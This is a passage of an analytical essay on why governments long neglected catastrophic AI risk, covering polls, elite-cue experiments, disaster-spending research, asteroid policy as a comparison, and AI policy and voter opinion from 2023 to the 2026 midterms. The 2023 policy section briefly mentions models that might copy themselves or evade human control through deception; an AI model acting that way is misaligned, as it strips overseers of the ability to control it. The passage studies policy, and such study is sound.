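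The psychology of extinction does little to explain AI's low rank, though. Someone who counts only immediate deaths would still count eight billion, and would presumably rank extinction well above inflation if it seemed likely. Nuclear war could also end humanity, and it topped the Rethink Priorities list. The difference in rank must therefore come from how probable or how near the two threats seem, which Schubert and his colleagues did not ask about. Rethink Priorities found that people's daily worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting it to do net harm than with expecting it to cause extinction. It suggested that losing a job may be easier to imagine than extinction.

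### Warnings from Musk and Hawking

If people take their priorities from prominent figures, a famous person's warning might have been enough to change those priorities. Such signals from politicians, experts and the press are called elite cues. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in the group's 2018 survey that tested a few of them.

All 2,000 respondents read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. A random quarter read nothing more. Another quarter also read an argument for staying ahead of China, with a quotation from a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official. The other two groups read that the two countries might rush to use military AI they could not fully understand or control, which could cause catastrophic accidents. One of these groups then read Musk's warning that competition over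 AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The other read a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization" but could also do good.

Respondents then judged one statement that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and another that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

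| Text | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further text | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Musk's warning | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Hawking's warning | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

GovAI concluded that the messages did little to change people's preferences, except that Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%." The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. The 27 percent appears to be a fall in the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In the raw answers, leaving out people who did not know, that average was 0.62 without any further text and 0.43 with Musk's warning, a drop of about 31 percent. GovAI's own estimate is presumably lower because of statistical adjustments.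 A drop of 0.19 is small on a scale that spans four points, and it looks large as a percentage only because the starting score was close to zero.

The effect may also be due to chance. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons, and even if none of the texts had any effect, there would be about a one in four chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one comparison would be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Hawking's text gives reason to suspect this, because it had the same first paragraph as Musk's but no visible effect on responses to either statement. If the Musk effect is real, it must have come from his quotation, perhaps because he mentioned a world war and blamed competition between countries, the subject of the investment statement. Hawking's quotation was closer to a warning of AI catastrophe, and people who read it answered almost exactly like people who had read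 nothing further.

The experiment is decent evidence that one paragraph from a celebrity does not change many people's minds about policy, but much weaker evidence about elite cues in general. Respondents read one text once and answered immediately, whereas in real politics people hear the same message for months from many sources, often from leaders of a party they already support. Musk and Hawking led no party, and the texts did not mention what Republicans or Democrats thought. GovAI suggested that opinion articles or videos might work better.

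GovAI also did not measure salience. Both statements were about relations with China, so a reader could have become much more worried about AI while still wanting the Pentagon to keep up. No one asked those readers a month later what the country's most important problem was.

The comparison group is also a problem, because Musk and Hawking had been warning about AI in the news since 2014 and some people in every group would already have heard them. If those earlier warnings had influenced opinion, the answers of people who read no further text would already have reflected part of the effect, and the experiment would not have measured that part.

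## How voters' priorities reach officials, and when officials act without them

AI's low rank among voters' priorities could explain official neglect only if those priorities guide officials. Several writers on catastrophic risk have argued that elections discourage governments from preparing for rare disasters, and research on disaster spending supports much of this argument. But governments also make policy on many subjects that voters rarely mention. Before 2023, these included asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity, and several problems with AI.

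### The electoral explanation in its advocates' words

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who also wrote widely on economics, gave an early version of this argument in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review of the book, described its subject as risks that could at worst end advanced civilisation, all of humanity or life on earth. According to RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner said in a talk about the book that the public had a limited grasp of how new technologies such as gene splicing could help terrorists.

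In *Panic & predictability* (The Jerusalem Post, 2006), an article on the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Posner wrote that politicians with limited terms have "foreshortened political horizons." A disaster expected once a century will probably strike after they have left office, so ignoring it poses little risk to their careers. Voters don't correct this, because people struggle to think about low probabilities and tend to dismiss them, which weakens support for paying for precautions.

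Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, cites an Army Corps of Engineers estimate that a flood like the one that hit New Orleans in 2005 had a 0.33 percent chance of happening there in any year, or almost 10 percent over thirty years. Over a four-year presidential term, the chance is 1 − 0.9967⁴, or about 1.3 percent. A president who neglected the levees therefore had a nearly 99 percent chance of finishing the term without such a flood.

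Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He wrote that politicians attend to the next election and the current news, and that voters won't punish them for ignoring a danger several elections away. He also reported a reason that has little to do with votes. In a passage that appears in Bayesian Investor's blog review of the book, also titled *The Precipice* (2020), he describes senior politicians and civil servants who were deeply concerned about existential risk but felt that addressing it was "above my pay grade." Because these officials were already concerned, they needed someone to tell them that the job was theirs rather than pressure from voters.

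In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill treat elections as one of many causes of political short-termism. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they prefer policies with quick, visible benefits that they can take credit for, and they hide or postpone the costs. John and MacAskill also blame poor information about the future, dependence on companies with short time horizons, round-the-clock news, and distrust of governments to keep long-term promises. If they are right, even an official certain of re-election would tend to neglect distant risks, so short-sighted policy is not in itself evidence that voters caused it.

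In the electoral part of the argument, voters have to notice a danger and rank it high enough to affect their choice of candidate. They also have to know which officials are responsible for it and what those officials did. Voters then reward or punish those officials at the next election, and officials who expect this will act on the danger beforehand.

Officials can respond to electoral pressure without anybody losing an election. The political scientists James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson argued in 1995 that politicians watch the public mood and adjust their policies before voters throw them out. No American election before 2023 was decided by concern about AI catastrophe, which is consistent with their argument, since officials may have judged correctly that nobody would base their vote on it.

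Voters may punish a president who failed to prepare for a flood, but no voters would survive human extinction to do the same. Any electoral pressure to prevent extinction has to come from fear beforehand, or from smaller accidents that people survive.

### How closely policy follows opinion

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed published research on how much public opinion affects policy in democracies. Opinion had an effect in about three quarters of the cases studied, and the effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public. The effect remained strong when researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. This fits the electoral explanation well, because it suggests that officials have the least reason to follow public opinion on subjects voters care little about, such as AI catastrophe.

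Burstein also warned that the findings might not apply widely, because researchers can measure the effect of opinion only where somebody has polled, and pollsters mostly ask about subjects that are already prominent. Burstein later addressed this sampling bias in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* by studying a random sample of proposals before Congress. *Democracy's Denominator*, by the political scientist Jason Barabas, also started from the policy agenda instead of existing polls. It covered hundreds of American issues between 1947 and 2000, and across that broader range public opinion had little or no relationship with what the government did.

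A weak relationship between voters' priorities and official action on obscure subjects makes it harder to explain inaction by low salience. Congress passes several hundred laws in a typical two-year term, and most of them deal with matters that hardly any voter would call the country's most important problem, such as patent procedure or inland shipping rules. Low salience removes one motive for acting, but officials usually have others. An explanation of why they did nothing about AI catastrophe also has to account for why those other motives were missing.

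### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

The most direct evidence that voters discourage prevention comes from American disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and estimates of the damage from floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more there than usual. Their model allowed for each county's usual voting pattern, the national result in each year, recent disaster damage and the party's share of the county's vote at the previous election.

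The spending variable is ln(dollars per person + 1), measured over the three years before each election. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raises it by ln(11 ÷ 2), or about 1.70. Multiplying 1.70 by each estimated effect gives the change in the vote share of the president's party.

| Spending raised from $1 to $10 per person | Change in vote share (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All disaster relief | +0.77 | 0.33 to 1.22 |
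| All preparedness | −0.23 | −0.58 to 0.12 |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.89 | 0.46 to 1.32 |
| Relief spent on collective needs | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.45 |

Healy and Malhotra estimated that about $27,000 in disaster relief spending produced one extra vote. They detected no effect of preparedness spending on votes, and even the upper end of their range for that effect was about a seventh of their estimate for relief.

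Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The long-run estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $3 to $27, but even $3 would be a good return. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra's results don't fit simple forgetfulness, although they called voters myopic. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the previous three years. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that a government started and finished within one presidential term, and large projects did no better than small ones. The clearest difference was that relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, such as farmers compensated for lost crops, but not when it paid for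 things like clearing debris. Protection from AI catastrophe would also be a collective benefit, with no payments to individuals.

A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, although experts had already been calling the danger a ticking time bomb before the hurricane. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 put repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The later survey's asking for one priority instead of two explains part of that drop, but probably not most of it.

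Some political scientists think officials have misread the public. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. Among hypothetical governors seeking re-election, those who raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as those who did the same for relief. Support for prevention was only a little lower in 2023, when the pandemic was less on people's minds.

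Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Gilens and his colleagues told people what each governor had done, whereas real voters rarely hear about a reinforced levee until it fails. They also raised the subject of disasters themselves, much as pollsters raised the subject of AI when they asked whether it was frightening. Before bringing up prevention, they asked an open-ended question about disaster spending, and 30 percent of respondents mentioned prevention and 33 percent relief. But because the question was about disasters, the answers don't show how often people think about disasters without being asked.

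Gilens and his colleagues also found some evidence outside surveys. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put eleven measures on natural disaster prevention to voters in general elections. Nine passed (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. One more defeat would have brought the disaster measures below that rate. The result still suggests that voters will pay for prevention when asked on a ballot, although supporters may have waited until just after a disaster to propose the measures.

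The electoral explanation of AI neglect depends less on whether voters want prevention than on whether officials expect to win votes for it. Evidence from both sides suggests fairly consistently that they don't. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness, and Gilens and his colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. An official who made the same mistake about AI would feel no pressure to act, even if most voters favoured precautions. Blaming voters would then be misleading, since the official had misjudged what they wanted.

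### Latent opinion, quiet politics and leaders who set the agenda

Officials may also respond to latent opinion because they fear what voters could come to demand. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1961 that politicians worry about it more than about the views people currently express. R. Douglas Arnold developed the idea in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He argued that a legislator deciding how to vote on an obscure bill considers whether a future opponent could connect the vote to some harm that people can feel. If so, the legislator may vote as though the public were already paying attention.

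Before 2023, an opponent would have struggled to make such an attack over AI catastrophe, because there was no obvious example of a visible injury or of an official decision that had led to one. The British exam algorithm had both, since students knew what grades they had lost and which department was responsible. A milder AI accident could still have exposed officials to this kind of attack. A far-sighted minister might therefore have taken precautions, though by Arnold's argument that minister would have had little reason to act before anyone else did.

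Small groups sometimes get their way while most voters pay no attention. Zhang notes that anti-vaccine groups in the United States pushed states to adopt non-medical exemptions from vaccination. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined the rules on hostile takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Company managers mostly got the rules they wanted because the subject was technical, voters ignored it, and politicians deferred to people who understood it. Businesses lost much of this advantage once a subject became prominent, as executive pay did.

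Culpepper argues that low salience gives more power to organised people who know the subject, so the result depends on what those people want. In AI, the best-organised experts worked for technology companies or in universities, and most of them were not asking governments to guard against catastrophe. The few who were had small budgets but some access to officials. Oxford and Cambridge both had research centres on catastrophic risk, which may help to explain why British ministers mentioned non-aligned general AI when most other governments did not.

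Leaders can also influence voters' priorities and policy views. In September 1989, shortly after President George H. W. Bush devoted a televised address to illegal drugs, 64 percent of Americans in a *New York Times*/CBS News poll named drugs as the country's most important problem. The address and the coverage around it almost certainly increased public concern about drugs, but Bush did not create that concern, since drugs had already been in the news for years. Using surveys that questioned the same people several times, Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policy positions. They change their vote over a policy much less often.

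Presidents and ministers, like the parties, may therefore have helped keep AI's salience low by saying little about the danger. No president talked about AI catastrophe every week, so we can't tell whether doing so would have created electoral pressure. Publishing a strategy was not enough, because many Americans did not know whether Trump had signed his 2019 order on AI. Leaders probably have to campaign on a subject, as Bush did on drugs, before many voters will rank it highly.

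### The search for asteroids

Asteroids are a useful comparison because a large one could also kill everyone, the chance in any year is tiny, and few people worry about it. Posner's Jerusalem Post article cites the object that exploded above Siberia in 1908 with the force of a hydrogen bomb. It was about 200 feet across and might have killed millions of people if it had exploded over a large city.

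Congress became interested in asteroid and comet impacts in the early 1990s, and NASA convened scientists who recommended a systematic telescope search. In July 1994 fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left marks that amateur astronomers could see through small telescopes. The House science committee promptly asked NASA for a plan to catalogue the larger objects that might threaten Earth. At a congressional hearing in May 1998, NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across within ten years. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer.

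In December 2005 Congress set NASA a much more ambitious goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. A year earlier, astronomers had briefly estimated that the asteroid Apophis had a chance of nearly 3 percent of hitting Earth in 2029, and the Indian Ocean tsunami had killed more than 200,000 people. Posner thought the tsunami had stimulated new interest in asteroid defence, partly because an asteroid landing in the sea could cause one.

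Congress acted on asteroids without voters ranking them as a high priority. Asteroids have never been a noticeable answer to Gallup's question about the most important problem, and in 1998 Americans were much more likely to name crime, education or moral decline. When the Pew Research Center asked about NASA's work in 2018, 62 percent wanted monitoring asteroids to be a top priority, compared with 13 percent for sending astronauts back to the Moon. But that was well after Congress had acted, and people were choosing among tasks for NASA, not among all the nation's problems. Asteroids therefore looked much like AI in the polls, because people expressed plenty of concern when pollsters raised the subject but almost never named it unprompted.

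It is hard to believe that many members of Congress expected to keep or lose their seats over near-Earth objects. Astronomers had a specific request, a few legislators took it up, and the cost was low enough that nobody had much reason to object. An advocate of the electoral explanation could argue that the Jupiter impact, the films and the tsunami gave legislators a reason to expect public interest. These events probably did help, but they fit the idea of latent opinion better than a simple response to voters' rankings.

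Mapping dangerous asteroids cost very little. Posner complained in 2006 that NASA spent only $4 million a year on it, out of a budget of more than $10 billion. That was less than one and a half cents per American. He treated this as a dramatic example of neglect, and given the stakes he had a point. NASA still reached the 1998 goal around 2011, only a few years late.

The 2005 goal was less successful. Congress set it without providing funding, and NASA reported in 2007 that it could not pay for the search from its existing budget. By the 2020 deadline, astronomers had found fewer than half of the objects. Spending on planetary defence had risen greatly by then, to about $150 million a year. Some of that money went to a spacecraft that deliberately struck a small asteroid in September 2022 and changed its orbit. So the government acted against a remote catastrophe without pressure from voters,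 but was slow to fund the work once it became expensive.

### AI policy that voters had not demanded

Governments also acted on other AI issues without waiting for voters. Canada announced a national AI strategy in 2017, and dozens of countries followed over the next five years. The European Commission drafted binding rules for companies. Companies, governments and civil society groups published dozens of sets of ethical principles, and many borrowed heavily from medical ethics. Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2020 that public opinion had not shaped much of the discussion among technologists and policymakers, though they expected it to become more influential. In 2021, Zhang wrote that public input into the ethical principles had been limited or costly.

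Almost no one in Gallup's surveys, when asked without prompting, named AI competitiveness, algorithmic bias or loss of control of AI as a priority. Even when the 2018 survey listed thirteen AI problems, respondents' ratings of their importance differed only slightly. Governments addressed competitiveness and bias but mostly left loss of control alone, so low public priority cannot by itself explain why they treated these issues differently.

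Among AI subjects, facial recognition most clearly shows something like the electoral mechanism. According to survey results that Zhang cites, 59 percent of US adults found it acceptable for the police to use the technology to assess security threats in public places. Democrats were considerably less favourable than Republicans. Several heavily Democratic cities and states adopted or proposed moratoriums on police use, while federal regulation made slow progress. Local officials may have been following local opinion, but they also faced civil liberties groups campaigning hard, and a named agency was already using a specific product. Either the campaigning or the existing use could have been enough to prompt action, even if few people ranked facial recognition among the country's main problems.

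One weakness of the comparison is that "AI" may be the wrong category. A voter worried about losing a job to software will probably name unemployment or the economy when Gallup asks, and one worried about Chinese military technology may name national security. Officials who promised an AI strategy could reasonably expect credit from both, even if almost no voters named AI itself.

### What the reply saves

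Voters rarely named any of the four subjects in the table as the country's most important problem, so the factors in the other columns must explain why governments treated the four differently.

| Subject | Link to existing concerns or organised groups | Method | Government action before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Astronomers and NASA | Telescopes and a countable target | Two search goals and a small budget |
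| National advantage in AI | Jobs, defence, companies and universities | Research funding and training | Strategies in dozens of countries |
| AI privacy and discrimination | Consumer and civil rights groups | Existing law on data, products and discrimination | Ethical principles, local moratoriums and a draft EU law |
| AI catastrophe | A few small nonprofits and research centres | No agreed method | Brief mentions and promises to monitor |

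Someone defending the electoral explanation could reply that officials will work on an obscure subject if it helps with a familiar one or costs almost nothing. National advantage affects jobs and defence, which voters do care about, and an asteroid search was cheap and easy to describe. On this view, work on AI catastrophe met neither condition.

The point about national advantage is convincing, and it means much of the explanation still holds. Politicians could announce an AI strategy as a plan for growth, and companies and universities would welcome the money. Preventing AI catastrophe might have required telling the same companies to slow down or submit to inspection. An official weighing the two would have seen plenty of support for the growth plan and organised opposition to the restrictions, with few voters likely to offset that opposition.

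Electoral pressure explains the attention to privacy less well. Hardly anyone names privacy as the most important problem facing the country either, although many people call it very important when asked. Europe regulated data mainly because it already had privacy laws, officials to enforce them, and organisations that pressed for more. Those are good explanations of why AI privacy got attention, but they don't depend on voters. Anyone who relies on them has to accept Culpepper's view that organised groups and experts decide policy on many subjects that voters ignore.

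People also help create the links between issues. AI catastrophe could have been linked to existing fears of war and terrorism as easily as competitiveness was linked to fears about jobs. A minister could have presented research on controlling advanced AI as national defence, and the British strategy went a little way in this direction by involving the security services and the military. Most governments did not try this, which suggests they had not accepted the danger as real or near enough. That obstacle is different from having no votes to gain.

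Cost does not explain much of the neglect either. A government could have started work on AI catastrophe for four million dollars a year, about what NASA was spending on asteroids. That would have paid for a small office to track progress in AI, test the most capable systems and report to the legislature, and no president would have lost an election over it. In 2016 the White House's own advisers had recommended tracking milestones in AI.

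Officials had a much clearer way to address the risk from asteroids. Astronomers could estimate how many large objects there were, count the ones they had found and tell Congress what another telescope would add. They also agreed on the basic physics of an impact. AI researchers had no comparable list to complete. They disagreed about whether general AI was decades away, and their estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from negligible to alarming. An official who asked how to spend four million dollars on AI risk would have received several incompatible answers. The lack of a clear method probably explains the absence of small, cheap measures better than the issue's low priority among voters does.

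Weak electoral pressure is most plausible as an explanation of why governments avoided expensive or contested measures. Congress's treatment of the 2005 asteroid goal is consistent with this, since setting the goal cost nothing but paying for it meant taking money from something else. Binding limits on the leading AI companies would have been far more contentious than funding a telescope to find asteroids. Officials who imposed such limits before 2023 could have expected lobbying, complaints about falling behind China, and no credit from voters.

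## Public concern and government action from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year the American and British governments had policies aimed at catastrophic risk from AI. Public worry rose a good deal in 2023, but voters ranked the danger hardly any higher among the issues they cared about. This does not quite fit the explanation that officials had previously done little because voters cared little, since in that case they should have begun to act after voters started ranking the danger higher.

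### Questions that pollsters repeated

In January 2023 Monmouth University repeated several questions from its 2015 poll. Worry that AI could threaten the existence of the human race had risen by 11 points, more than twice the margin of error on the difference. Other answers, which AI Impacts lists, had barely changed.

| Monmouth University's question | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% | 55% |
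| AI will do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| AI will hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| AI will hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |

Americans had apparently become more afraid of extinction without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general. ChatGPT may have contributed, since 60 percent of the 2023 sample had heard of it or something similar. But two polls almost eight years apart can't show when the fear grew.

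Pew's polls show more precisely when the mood changed. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. By the summer of 2023, according to AI Impacts, it was 52 percent, and the share who were more excited than concerned had fallen from 15 to 10 percent. So the rise took about eight months. It doesn't seem to have continued, because Pew found 52 percent again in June 2026, after three years in which AI had become far more capable. Many people who were mainly concerned in 2023 may have been much more concerned by 2026, but Pew's question didn't measure how strong their concern was.

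The share of Americans who agreed that AI requires careful management also grew, from 83 percent in 2018 (Zhang and Dafoe originally reported 82) to 91 percent in GovAI's February 2023 release. AI Impacts cautions that these were partial results and may not be representative. Disagreement fell only from 5 to 3 percent, so most of the net gain came from people who had earlier given no opinion.

Rethink Priorities came closest to measuring a change in salience. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In early June Rethink Priorities asked a new sample its April question about daily worry. The share who worried "a lot" or "nearly all the time"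 was still 8 percent, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21 to 24 percent, barely more than chance would explain. Yet 59 percent of the June sample agreed with the statement.

### Polls and policy in 2023

The table sets polls from AI Impacts' catalogue, with the dates given there, beside the main government steps.

| 2023 | What Americans told pollsters | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
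| 30 January | 55% worried about a threat to human existence (Monmouth) | |
| 4 May | | Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 15 May | 61% thought AI's uncontrollable effects could risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | |
| 22 May | 54% thought AI a danger to humanity, 31% a benefit (Quinnipiac) | |
| 7 June | | Britain announced a summit on AI safety |
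| 21 July | | Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 24 July | 71% wanted Congress to make the commitments law (Ipsos) | |
| Summer | 52% more concerned than excited (Pew) | |
| 30 October | | President Biden signed an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | | Governments met at Bletchley Park in England |

Some of these measures addressed catastrophe. The companies promised to test new models before release, including testing whether they could help with biological weapons or copy themselves. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and its definition of such models covered those that might evade human control through deception. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration saying that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Britain and the United States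 each set up an institute to test models. This was a large change from earlier strategies, which had given the subject a few paragraphs.

Pollsters had found widespread worry before Harris's meeting, so in that sense public concern came before government action. But they had also found a lot of worry in 2015, and little policy had followed. Almost nobody in Gallup's surveys in the spring of the meeting named technology as the most important problem. When governments began to act, people were somewhat more worried than before, but the issue's salience was about the same.

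The order of events is weaker evidence of causes than it might seem. ChatGPT became available to voters, experts and officials at the same time, and each group could have drawn conclusions from it independently. A minister could learn that AI had improved by using the chatbot, without seeing a poll. Some polls also followed policy, as when Ipsos asked about the companies' commitments after the White House had announced them. Only 48 percent of respondents trusted the companies to keep those commitments, and Congress passed no law that year to enforce them.

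### Whom officials cited

When officials explained their actions, they mostly talked about experts and the technology. In a speech on 26 October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement and said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then told people they did not need to lose sleep over this. Politicians responding to public fear might well try to calm it, but they would have little reason to play it down if they hoped to win votes from it.

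Biden's order cited the speed of AI's advance as a reason to act. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told a reporter that the president had seen fake pictures of himself and heard cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had added to his worries. Companies had more direct access to government than any group of voters. Their chief executives met Harris and Sunak in May, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee the same month to consider licensing powerful models.

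These statements are only moderate evidence of motive, since politicians would generally rather be seen taking expert advice than reading polls. Still, officials could see a change in what experts were saying. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council used private-sector experts' long timelines as a reason to wait, but by mid-2023 the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about extinction.

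Legislators also worked on AI, but mainly on problems other than catastrophic risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 bills in 2023, 440 percent more than the year before, and enacted 14. The new state laws covered subjects such as police use of AI, profiling, and faked videos in political advertising. The measures on catastrophic risk came from presidents and prime ministers, who could act without a legislative vote.

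### Local elected officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues also surveyed elected county, city and township officials across the United States, 524 in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Local officials were not responsible for preventing human extinction, but they do have to win elections, and few other surveys asked politicians the same questions about AI before and after ChatGPT's release.

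| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The gap between the parties on regulation halved, from 32 points to 16, because Republicans moved much further than Democrats did. Officials' views of the long run went from evenly divided to strongly pessimistic. Sampling error can't explain changes this large, but the officials who agreed to answer questions about AI in 2023 may have differed from those who agreed a year earlier.

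The officials probably changed their minds for the same reasons as other people who had tried ChatGPT or read about it. Electoral pressure does not obviously explain the shift. Across the two surveys, 57 percent of the officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so most had little reason to expect voters to judge them on it. In addition, 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make such decisions, and 30 percent felt adequately informed.

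They expected dangers fairly similar to those the public expected. For the years 2025 to 2050, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance, 69 percent expected more misinformation, 64 percent weaker data security and 59 percent more political polarisation. A smaller majority, 53 percent, saw a threat to American democracy. Forty-eight percent thought AI would reduce jobs in their own community, and 17 percent thought it would add them. War between great powers was the reported item closest to a global catastrophe, and 24 percent said they did not know how AI would affect its likelihood.

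The officials' preferred policies matched these worries. Eighty percent thought stricter data privacy rules would benefit the country, and 76 percent favoured retraining for workers. Seventy-two percent supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", but such rules could apply to a biased hiring program as easily as to a machine that escapes control. If national politicians thought roughly as these officials did, public demand for regulation would have led them to address privacy and jobs first.

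### Policy after 2023

Not all of the 2023 policies on catastrophic risk lasted. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so the party evidently did not fear that this would lose votes. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Low salience had not prevented Biden from signing the order, but it also meant that Trump could cancel it while losing almost no political support.

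Europe's rules were harder to undo because they were in legislation. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in 2024. Unlike the 2021 draft, the final text requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," and its preamble mentions problems in keeping control of such systems. The draft was organised around particular uses of AI, and officials added the new rules after ChatGPT made it look out of date.

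In California, the cost to companies seems to have influenced legislation. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters and exposed them to lawsuits. Much of the industry had lobbied against it. A year later he signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Congress acted similarly on asteroids, readily setting a goal but being slow to fund it.

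### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

By 2026, pollsters regularly included AI in their lists of election issues. Its rank depended heavily on how many issues people could choose.

In May, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in contested House districts to pick the top priority for Congress (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). One percent picked AI, the same share as housing, while 15 percent picked government corruption. By contrast, 35 percent of adults put AI among the most important issues for their vote in an AP-NORC survey of 8 to 12 October, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the same survey, 85 percent chose the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent healthcare and 64 percent the war in Iran. These five shares add up to 337 percent, so respondents chose more than three issues on average,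 and a third of them could choose AI even if few considered it the most important.

Some of the difference may be a real rise between May and October. In September, the news prominently featured warnings from AI company insiders that the technology could kill everyone (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). But technology was still at 1 percent in Gallup's open-ended question that month. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

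Voters did not firmly associate AI with either party. Rothschild reports that in a September New York Times/Siena poll, 42 percent trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led, though the lead was well within the margin of error. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found Democrats ahead on AI by 42 to 29 percent the same month. Sixteen percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4 to 6 percent for each of the other six issues. Neither party had given voters a clear position. Rothschild describes Trump as favouring rapid development and attacking "doomers," other Republicans as more nuanced, and Democrats as lacking a common position.

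The strongest sign that voters held politicians responsible for AI was their dislike of officials who supported local data centres. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 percent of registered voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8 percent liked them. The share who disliked such officials was 75 percent among Democratic voters and 44 percent among Republican voters. In an October Gallup survey cited by EconoTimes, 30 percent of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran.

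A data centre is visible, it uses local land and electricity, and a known official approves or blocks it. An opponent can therefore connect a politician's vote to something people can feel, as R. Douglas Arnold's theory of obscure legislation requires. Worry about the environment probably contributed too, since PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year. Someone can oppose a data centre because of power bills without having a view on superintelligence.

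It is harder to say how many voters had catastrophe in mind. The 35 percent in AP-NORC's poll chose "artificial intelligence" as a whole, and they could have been thinking of jobs, electricity prices, faked videos or human extinction. Quinnipiac's questions were more specific about what people wanted done. EconoTimes reports that 91 percent considered AI guardrails important and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The second result is more informative because the question included a drawback, while the importance of guardrails, like the need for careful management, is hard to disagree with. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll, 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. But candidates also have positions on prices and healthcare, so a voter who prefers stricter AI rules may still vote for a candidate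 who opposes them.

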